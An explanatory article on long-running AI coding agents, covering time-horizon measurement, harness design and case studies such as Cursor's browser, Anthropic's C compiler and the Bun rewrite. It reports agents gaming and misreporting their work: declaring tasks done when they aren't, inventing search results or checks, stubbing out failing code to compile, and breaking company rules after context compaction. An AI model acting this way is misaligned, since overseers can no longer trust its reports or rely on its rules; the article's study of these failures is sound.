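# AI agents that work alone for hours: what they can do, what they cost and what they mean for knowledge work

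## From chatbot turns to delegated runs

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works towards a goal by taking actions. It might run a command, search the web or edit a file, then read the result and choose its next action. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer, whereas an agent can work for minutes, hours and, by 2026, days without further input, then deliver work such as a repaired program or a report. People call this delegation, and they call the period between the instruction and the result a run. Most well-documented runs are programming tasks, partly because a computer can check much of a program's behaviour automatically.

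Developers and journalists usually describe a run by its length in hours, but at least four different things are measured in hours, and people often use a figure for one as if it described another. A small repair job illustrates the differences.

### One failing program, fixed twice

Suppose a shop owner has a short program that reads a file of invoices and prints the month's total. One morning it stops with an error message.

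With a chatbot, the owner copies the program and the error message into the chat window. The model processes this text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers charge for the tokens it reads and writes. A few seconds later, it produces four new lines of code that should handle the cause of the error, an invoice date in an unfamiliar format. The owner pastes the lines into the program, runs it and gets another error, because a different part of the program reads the same date. The owner copies that error into the chat window too, and on the third exchange the program prints the total. The model wrote all the corrections, but the owner did everything else, from opening the file to deciding that the job was finished.

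Delegating the job takes one instruction: "The program crashes on the October invoices. Make it handle every date in that file, leave the existing tests unchanged, and stop when they pass." Tests are small programs that check whether a larger one gives the right answer on known inputs. A language model produces only text and cannot open a file by itself, so it first writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to list the files in the folder. This is called a tool call. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request, adds the list of files to the record of the run and passes the record back to the model, which writes its next tool call. In this way the agent reads the program, runs it, gets the error, changes four lines and runs the tests. One test fails, so the agent searches for other places that use the date, finds a second one, changes that too and runs the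 tests again. After a dozen or so tool calls, the model writes a closing summary with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the run.

In principle, the gap between the two is small. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and the harness together as the agent. By that definition, even a question-answering system qualifies if someone delegates the answering to it and checks the answers. Its harness only gives the model the question and the background material, and its workspace, meaning the files and applications it works on, doesn't change. In the invoice job, the test results go back to the model without the owner having to pass them on, and nobody could leave the job running overnight otherwise.

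Xu and colleagues also distinguish execution from verification, the step in which tests, a person or another model check the outcome against the request. Delegated work still needs this step. If none of the owner's tests includes an invoice dated 29 February, the agent can pass them all and leave that case broken, and someone has to find the error.

The record of the run grows with every tool call, because the instruction, the program text, and every error message and test result stay in it. A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, a limit called its context window. The invoice job might use only a few thousand tokens, far below the limit, but long runs get close to it. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before it is full. A harness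 that keeps an agent working for a day therefore has to store notes outside the window and shorten what stays inside.

Some jobs can also be split up. If the owner had forty such programs, the agent could start forty more copies of the model, called subagents, each with its own context window and one program to repair. The subagents work at the same time and report back to the agent that started them, which needs to read only their reports.

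### Four quantities measured in hours

Run time is the clock time an agent spends on a job. Total agent time is the sum of the run times of all the agents on the job, including those working in parallel. Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need to do the same job without AI. A time horizon describes an agent rather than a job. It is the length of task, in human-equivalent time, that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

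Suppose the agent in the invoice case takes 4 minutes to write a program that would take a programmer 30 minutes, and that its 50% time horizon is 2 hours.

| Quantity | One program, one agent | Forty programs, forty subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Total agent time | 4 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Human-equivalent time | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Time horizon (50%) | 2 hours | 2 hours |

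An agent may do twenty hours of human work in four minutes and still be unable to manage a twenty-hour task. METR, the Berkeley research nonprofit that introduced the time horizon and publishes the best-known measurements of it, makes this distinction in the questions and answers accompanying its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task, in METR's sense, cannot easily be split up this way. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

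Each of the four measures has weaknesses. Run time can include long idle periods. Osmani describes hosting services that let an agent pause for hours, using no computing power, until a person approves its next step. Total agent time measures effort but is a poor measure of results, since ten subagents that all repeat the same search accumulate ten times the hours for one answer.

Human-equivalent time depends on who does the task. METR takes its times mainly from skilled contractors who have little background in each task, and it advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. The programmer who wrote the invoice program might fix it in five minutes, so if the agent saves that programmer's time, the thirty-minute figure would overstate the saving sixfold.

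The time horizon probably causes the most confusion, because its name suggests how long an agent works. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) repeats a remark by MIT Technology Review that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart. METR itself says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. A METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, calls it "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate, where "serial" refers to work whose steps have to follow one another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data, states that the method ignores how long the AI takes. An agent that finished every task in a second and one that needed a week would get the same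 horizon if they succeeded on the same tasks.

### Seven hours for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the shopping company Rakuten tried the model on a demanding refactor of open-source code, which ran independently for seven hours. Fortune (2025) quoted Rakuten's general manager for AI as saying that the model "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours". VentureBeat took the figure as a sign that AI could now tackle "day-long projects".

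METR's measurements of the same model look like a contradiction. METR first published a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 20 minutes for Opus 4. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 86 minutes on the original set of tasks (95% confidence interval 44 to 144 minutes) and 101 minutes on a larger set (58 to 170 minutes). In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates, so these figures may be slightly off, but both intervals end below three hours.

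Seven hours is how long the model ran, while 86 minutes is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. This difference doesn't explain the gap between the figures, because converting run time to human time widens it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At three times human speed, a seven-hour run would correspond to 21 hours of human work, about fifteen times the measured 86 minutes, and Opus 4 should nearly always have failed at a single task of that length.

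The nature of the job probably explains a good deal. Refactoring means reorganising a program's code without changing what it does. A big refactor can often be broken into hundreds of similar edits, each of which the agent can test before moving on. Seven hours of that is closer to METR's thousand mathematics problems than to its example of the complex system. It is hard to know from outside whether Rakuten's refactor was of this kind. Anthropic gave no estimate of how long a programmer would have needed, so nobody can convert the seven hours into human-equivalent time.

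Anthropic's number also comes from one customer's success, reported in a launch announcement, while METR runs an agent six times on each task and counts the failures. An agent can still succeed on individual tasks longer than its 50% horizon. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its success depended heavily on the task, and a company showing off a model will naturally choose tasks that suit it.

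Run time can also increase for reasons unrelated to ability. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens in an hour. On a service a tenth as fast, the same model needs ten hours to write the same text, and its owner could advertise a ten-hour run. METR does not publish exact completion times for agents because they vary so much with the company that hosts the model and the setup around it. Slow tests also lengthen runs. If the tests take twenty minutes, every attempt at a repair takes at least that long. An agent may also go round in circles, and that time still counts as run time. Osmani mentions agents that bring back a bug they fixed nine turns earlier.

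Run time is still useful evidence. Earlier agents often stopped too soon, losing track of the task or reporting it complete when it was not, so seven hours of sustained work did show something new. Osmani distinguishes long-horizon reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out many dependent steps, from long-running execution, in which a process keeps running for hours or days. He attributes reasoning mostly to the quality of the model and execution mostly to the harness. The Rakuten run was good evidence about execution, but METR's horizon is the better guide to reasoning, at least for the software tasks with clear success criteria that make up most of its collection.

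### From minutes to days

Run times and time horizons have both grown quickly since 2024, but at different rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a 50% time horizon of between 5 and 9 minutes, depending on METR's tasks and software. A year later, VentureBeat described earlier models as having "minutes-long attention spans". In 2025 developers began to report runs of several hours, and by the autumn Anthropic was describing more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. Time horizons were much shorter that year, reaching about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Runs of several days became an ordinary product in 2026. Osmani recounts that in April Google was selling a service for agents that "run autonomously for days at a time", and Xu and colleagues wrote in October that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code support work over multiple days and sessions. Time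 horizons in 2026 are longer but much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November METR introduced much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, the technology writer Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new measurements, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

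## How an agent is kept working for hours

A run that lasts for days repeats the same cycle as the four-minute repair of the invoice program. The model requests an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before requesting the next one. Longer runs depend much more on what surrounds the cycle, especially the written goal, the tests and the notes that carry over when the context window fills up.

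### From the goal to the stopping rule

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that a single request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can lead to hundreds of tool calls. As in the invoice job, the cycle stops when the model writes a message without a tool call, whether or not the job is finished.

People who want a run to last therefore write far more than a one-line request. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes how OpenAI kept Codex building a design tool for about 25 hours using four text files. The first set out what the tool had to do, what was out of scope, and a list of checks headed "done when". The second divided the work into milestones small enough to finish in one pass, each with commands to test it. The third gave Codex working instructions, such as keeping its changes small. In the fourth, Codex recorded what it had finished, what it had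 decided and why, and which problems remained.

For each milestone, Codex went through the rest of the loop, editing the code, running the tests, reading the errors and making repairs. The plan required it to fix any failed check before the next milestone, so that later work would not depend on broken code. Choi considers the written files the most important part of the method. That is plausible, but there was only one run, and none without the files to compare it with.

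A poorly written goal does more damage in a long run than in a short one, because the agent spends more time following it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, saw this when it set hundreds of agents to build a web browser. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents were first instructed to implement the published specifications, and they went deep into features that websites rarely use. The instructions also left out speed, which the agents did not prioritize until Cursor added explicit requirements and time limits. An engineer at Anthropic dealt with short instructions by adding a planner, an agent that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Without it, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer kept technical detail out of the plan because a mistake there would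 spread to all the code that followed.

Agents also stop too early. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to rebuild whole programs. In one set of tasks, the agent had the documentation and a working copy of the original program for comparison, and the researchers graded the result with hidden tests. They read 17 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks, and in every run the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent was rebuilding a database tool, but its checks never connected to a database.

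On a task called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests. It reached 75% when one sentence was added to its instructions, telling it to try out every part of the original program first and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. Across the hard tasks, the extra sentence raised scores by 6.7 percentage points on average, but the median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. The sentence didn't help the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked for about twice as long before stopping and passed 88% of the atlas tests without it.

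Agents can't be relied on to judge their own work. The Anthropic engineer found that they confidently praised work a person would call mediocre, so he or she had a separate evaluator agent open the finished application in a browser and click through it as a user would. In one test, the task was to build a program for making retro video games. An agent working alone produced an editor that looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and an evaluator, the game was playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The evaluator also needed several rounds of tuning, because early versions found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work.

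### Past one context window

When the record of a run grows past a set number of tokens, most harnesses compact it, which means they replace it with a shorter version and continue from there. Bolin explains that Codex users originally had to request this, and the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically.

A summary written to keep the current job moving can leave out a rule that applies to every job. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with sessions that began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. A long stretch of unrelated work followed, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also had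 other models check 81 of the compacted records, and they judged that the rule had survived in 18. The agents broke no rules in those 18 cases, but did in 40% of the other 63.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Models kept following rules against obviously harmful actions, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, much more reliably, probably because they refuse such requests without being told to.

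When the harness copied the rule back in after each compaction, which took only about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that harnesses usually leave out of compaction, did not decay. The 30% figure also depends on how much the harness compresses. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when Chen raised the summary length from 15 words to 300.

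Compaction also continues the same conversation, so habits that have built up in it can persist. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit, and that compaction did not stop this. They switched to context resets, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty window and a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 showed little of this behaviour, so the engineer who built the game maker dropped the resets and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the episode as an example of how a harness can remain in place after the weakness it was built to correct has gone.

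A new session has no memory of earlier ones, so the information it needs to continue the project must be saved in files. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Anthropic's harness of November 2025 saved a list of features, a progress file, a script to set up the project, a record of which features pass their tests, and a Git repository. Git, a version control system, keeps every saved version of the code with a short note, so a new session can see what the last one changed and undo an edit that went wrong. The test results let the new session measure progress without relying on the previous session's assessment of its own work.

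The longest documented example of this approach comes from Salesforce. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result, while a person checked in once a day. A clock triggered the agent 211 times. Each time, the agent read a short status file, the person's earlier decisions and the plan, then acted. The harness kept the session open until the agent had updated the status file. The agent could read at most forty lines of any log, and other agents summarised the rest. Its context was emptied or compacted 47 times, and it referred 25 questions to the person.

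The notes also changed how the agent worked. One worker agent stopped watching a training job before the job had ended, which left a computer idle. The agent wrote a rule against this into every later set of instructions. When it happened again, the rule became part of the harness, which then prevented workers from stopping while their jobs were running. Nijkamp and colleagues present the campaign as proof that such a run is possible, but a single deployment can't show how often such runs would succeed.

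### Planners and workers

Cursor's browser was too large for one agent to build in a reasonable time. The company first tried a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and repeatedly reported success far too soon. Cursor then tried running many agents as equals. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

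Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected any change based on an out-of-date copy of the file. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe edits. None took on the difficult parts of the browser, and work continued for long periods without progress.

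Dividing the roles helped, although it took several versions. In the first, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This fixed most of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor, which now had to plan, assign tasks, review code and combine the results. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and report that it had finished when it hadn't.

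In Cursor's final design, a main planner breaks the goal into tasks but writes no code. It can hand a whole area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a single report, including any doubts and discoveries. Workers never communicate with each other. Cursor removed an agent that checked and combined all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers ended up queueing for it.

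Cursor also stopped requiring every saved change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents abandoned their tasks to fix it. The final version tolerated a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a separate clean-up before any release. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour. That rate measures activity, and Cursor published no controlled comparison of the finished code.

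Lyu and colleagues made such a comparison on smaller jobs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and let the main agent decide how to use subagents. Across the models and benchmarks they tested, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. The gain from subagents was also smaller than the average difference between two runs of the same setup on the same task, which was about 7 points. The gain was larger on hard tasks where the agents had an original program to compare with.

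The two accounts are compatible. In the study, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 40 minutes or less for an average task, so splitting the task up could save little time. Splitting also carried risks. In a longer run, the main agent was combining the parts of a compiler and added a check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. In another case, nine subagents each wrote one library for a programming language. Some of the libraries needed a shared mechanism in the core of the program, but no agent had built it.

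### One long session or several short ones

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to start again with an empty context. They took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and had two agents continue it. One resumed the old conversation, with compaction as needed, and the other began a new conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions scored higher during the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models. By the end, the scores were close in five of the six.

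In the sixth, the old session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a broad range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SLA, that starts a new session for every attempt. It is meant for problems where a computer can score each solution but nobody knows the best possible score. The harness keeps all the candidate programs and their results. At regular intervals, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of the results and assigns an experiment to each of several Workers. A Worker sees the task, its assignment, its latest program and feedback on its previous attempt, but not what the other Workers are doing.

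The researchers compared SLA with three other systems, using the same models and number of tokens for each. SLA had the best final result on all nine tasks, though its lead was slight on some. In the best-replicated test, each system had to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, with three runs per system and a billion tokens per run. SLA averaged 1,112 cycles, compared with 1,276 for SwarmResearch, the best competitor. SLA reached SwarmResearch's final level after 68 million tokens, while SwarmResearch needed 986 million.

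On four large programming tasks the order depended on when the researchers looked. Each score below comes from a single run.

| Task | Best competitor, 175M tokens | SLA, 175M tokens | Best competitor, 700M tokens | SLA, 700M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML parser in assembly language | 19.7 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| Git rewritten in Zig | 24.3 | 20.4 | 28.0 | 28.8 |
| Dart rewritten in Haskell | 26.7 | 15.4 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
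| Compiler for Lua | 83.0 | 80.2 | 90.7 | 96.2 |

Long sessions also failed in CORAL, one of the three competing systems, which resumes each agent's old conversation whenever the agent stalls. In one run, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and the run went on to use a billion tokens. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents made no tool calls. Restarting didn't help, because each agent returned to the conversation in which it had already decided to stop. In another CORAL run, two agents built the same feature from the same starting code and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had left a note claiming it.

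Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of SLA mattered by restarting it from saved points and removing one part at a time. Without the Advisor's assignments, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and starting point. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Letting Workers read everyone else's history and programs made the small program only 5 to 11 cycles slower over 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles slower over a full run of a billion.

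These experiments are good evidence for giving each agent a narrow view and a specific assignment. But all of the variants began each attempt with a new session, so the experiments don't isolate the benefit of short sessions. The comparison by Lyu and colleagues tests that benefit more directly, and it found a faster start much more often than a better final result.

### Errors that later steps build on

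Notes and fresh sessions can also preserve a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Alex. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

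Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The largest group, 42%, were bad decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent had made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out. In 68 of the runs, evidence of the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, they mentioned the evidence and carried on. One agent searching for gyms noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

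Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A few failures came from the harness. A text search of 58 logs from one of the systems found that the model provider's content filter had cut off 26 runs. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

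These figures need some caution because a language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators. Many of the runs were also short question-answering jobs, with a median of nine steps in the largest group. But research on coding agents supports the finding about early errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by hand and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover.

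If errors start early and agents ignore the evidence against them, an independent check after each part of the job should help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that adds such a check. A manager keeps a list of what is done and what remains, and defines one subtask at a time. An executor carries out each subtask in a fresh session. An auditor, which can inspect the files and the screen but not change them, then checks the result. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor found evidence that it is. The table gives the results with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles.

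| Benchmark | Tasks completed, ordinary setup | Tasks completed, LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with ordinary setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many, counting output only |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

Individual runs show where the gains came from. In one task, a window in a network analysis program stopped responding, and the ordinary agent retried the same step more than 400 times. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and later executors looked for the missing evidence directly, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92. In another task, the agent had to use the word processor to correct the heading styles in a document. The ordinary agent instead edited the underlying file, saw that the headings looked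 right and stopped. It scored zero.

The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench comparisons are more convincing than the OSWorld one because in each, both setups used the same model and underlying agent software. Extra tokens may explain part of the gain on WeaveBench, but LongHorizon-Harness used fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench. On OSWorld, the ordinary setup could only operate the screen one action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, so some of that gain may come from command-line access rather than auditing.

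The effect of checking on total token use seems to depend on the model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the harness raised Qwen's average use from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, it cut average use from 16.5 million to 11.1 million tokens, and the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stronger model needed fewer rounds of correction.

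## Long coding runs on record

Rakuten's seven-hour run and the 30 hours of coding that Anthropic described in autumn 2025 became known for their length. In early 2026, developers began to publish fuller accounts that included token counts, costs or the finished code, so other programmers could check at least some of their claims.

### A design tool and a web browser

The simplest case is OpenAI's design tool, which GPT-5.3-Codex built in a 25-hour run that Choi guided with four text files. The model started from an empty folder, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool lets users arrange shapes, text and buttons, see the changes appear in another browser tab, restore earlier versions and export a design as code. Choi calls the result "not perfect or production-ready" and does not say what the run cost.

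Cursor's browser was a far bigger job. Hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked at the same time for close to a week, making about 10 million tool calls and writing over a million lines of code. According to Lin, the system needed no help once it started, but people revised the instructions between runs. An early version had settled on a design that couldn't grow into a full browser.

Cursor's chief executive announced that the agents had written the part that displays web pages "from scratch". A forum user, nindalf, looked at the project's dependencies, the ready-made packages it relies on, and found html5ever and cssparser, which read web pages and their style rules. Both come from Servo, a browser engine begun at Mozilla. A third package, rquickjs, gives programs access to an existing engine for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The user also called the project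 "plain slop" and complained that the code didn't compile, so nobody could run it.

Lin later conceded that the agents had used some packages they could have written themselves, and blamed the instructions. Cursor fixed this in a later run by listing libraries the agents must not use. Lin also said that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected faults in the code. The build may also have failed because Cursor chose to tolerate small errors while the agents worked.

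nindalf's description of the browser as "just servo" goes too far, since a list of dependencies can't show how much of the remaining code does useful work. But the chief executive's claim was wrong as stated. Fortune (2026) described the browser as buggy and incomplete. A few months later, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

Agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, which was longer than the browser run. Lin reported that the new code passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful review.

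### A compiler and a web framework

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an attempt at Anthropic to have agents write a compiler for the language C that could build the Linux operating system. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. It can build a working Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

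Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. The others chose their own tasks and usually picked the next obvious problem. Most of the human effort went into finding good test suites and writing more checks, including new ones when Claude made new kinds of mistake. Near the end, for example, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic tests for every change.

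When the 16 agents tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, the standard free C compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If Linux failed to run, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

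The finished compiler still depends on GCC in places. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC processor requires a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for this step. Claude had also only begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Both were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The code that Claude's compiler produces is less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisation is turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, without full success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

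Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Lattner also argued that AI is taking over rewriting and translation work, which makes design and judgment more important. Carlini had published the faults along with the code, so his assessment and Lattner's don't conflict much.

Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, rebuilt Next.js in the same month. Next.js is a framework, a ready-made foundation for building websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineering manager directed Claude through more than 800 sessions, at a cost of about $1,100 in tokens. The replacement, vinext, covers 94% of the functions that Next.js 16 offers developers. Cloudflare had tried to build a replacement once before, without AI, and failed.

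Accounts of the human role differ. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* quotes Cloudflare's chief technology officer as telling the consultancy that "no [human] hands have been on the keyboard". Faulkner describes spending a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, defining the tasks one at a time and correcting course regularly. Claude confidently proposed some changes that didn't match how Next.js behaves. The chief technology officer's remark is a fair description of who typed the code, but it could easily mislead someone planning to leave an agent alone with a similar job.

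Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* describes how a team at OpenAI spent five months building a product of about a million lines of code, none of them written by hand, with people steering the work throughout. The product has daily users inside the company, and the team estimates that it took a tenth of the time that manual coding would have.

Cloudflare announced that one customer was already using vinext on CIO.gov, a live US government website. Faulkner called vinext experimental and warned that it had not yet handled heavy traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* objected that this warning was buried midway through the announcement.

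### Larger and better-measured runs

The most expensive run with a published cost translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, and people now use the result every day. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes in Bun. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. In May 2026, agents using mainly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once.

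Sumner was actively involved in the work. To prepare, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and ran a trial on three files before the other 1,445. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. In the first minutes, agents disrupted one another's unsaved work with Git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

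Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports. Willison (2026) quotes an estimated cost of $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Its use of the Rust version is better evidence of a usable product than any test score in this section, although according to Willison, that version had apparently not yet reached an ordinary public release of Bun in July.

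The project's public history also supports Sumner's account of the human role. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz counted 88 saved changes from Sumner's own computer, including decisions on architecture and the final merge. The agents' changes typically arrived nine seconds apart, which is much too fast to compile the program in between. Sumner had told the agents not to run slow commands while they wrote the first version.

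Cursor's next experiment was smaller but better designed. Its agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the original code, the program itself, its tests and internet access. It graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. It also compared its old harness with a new one, using four combinations of models.

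After four hours, the new harness had reached between 73% and 85% with the four combinations of models, and all four later reached 100%. Costs ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Staff also read the code for signs of cheating. But the code Cursor released comes from a separate run by Opus 4.8 alone, which the company graded only informally.

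*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler, jcc, which agents built from an empty project. Of the runs published in the second half of 2026, this is probably the strongest that researchers have documented in detail. The agents worked for 123.4 hours over 1,019 recorded sessions, and some delegated work through five levels. jcc passed all 220 cases in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another. The four it failed involve non-standard extensions of C that jcc restricts by design. Both suites are much easier to handle than Linux, so the perfect score on the first doesn't mean jcc is a better compiler than Carlini's.

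Bigger claims followed in November. Rakt's *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d'exploitation en 8 jours* (2026) credits Anthropic's newest model with creating an operating system in eight days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to translate it into a language in which a computer can check every step.

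The table compares the six company projects that have the fullest accounts. "Not given" marks a gap in the developer's written account.

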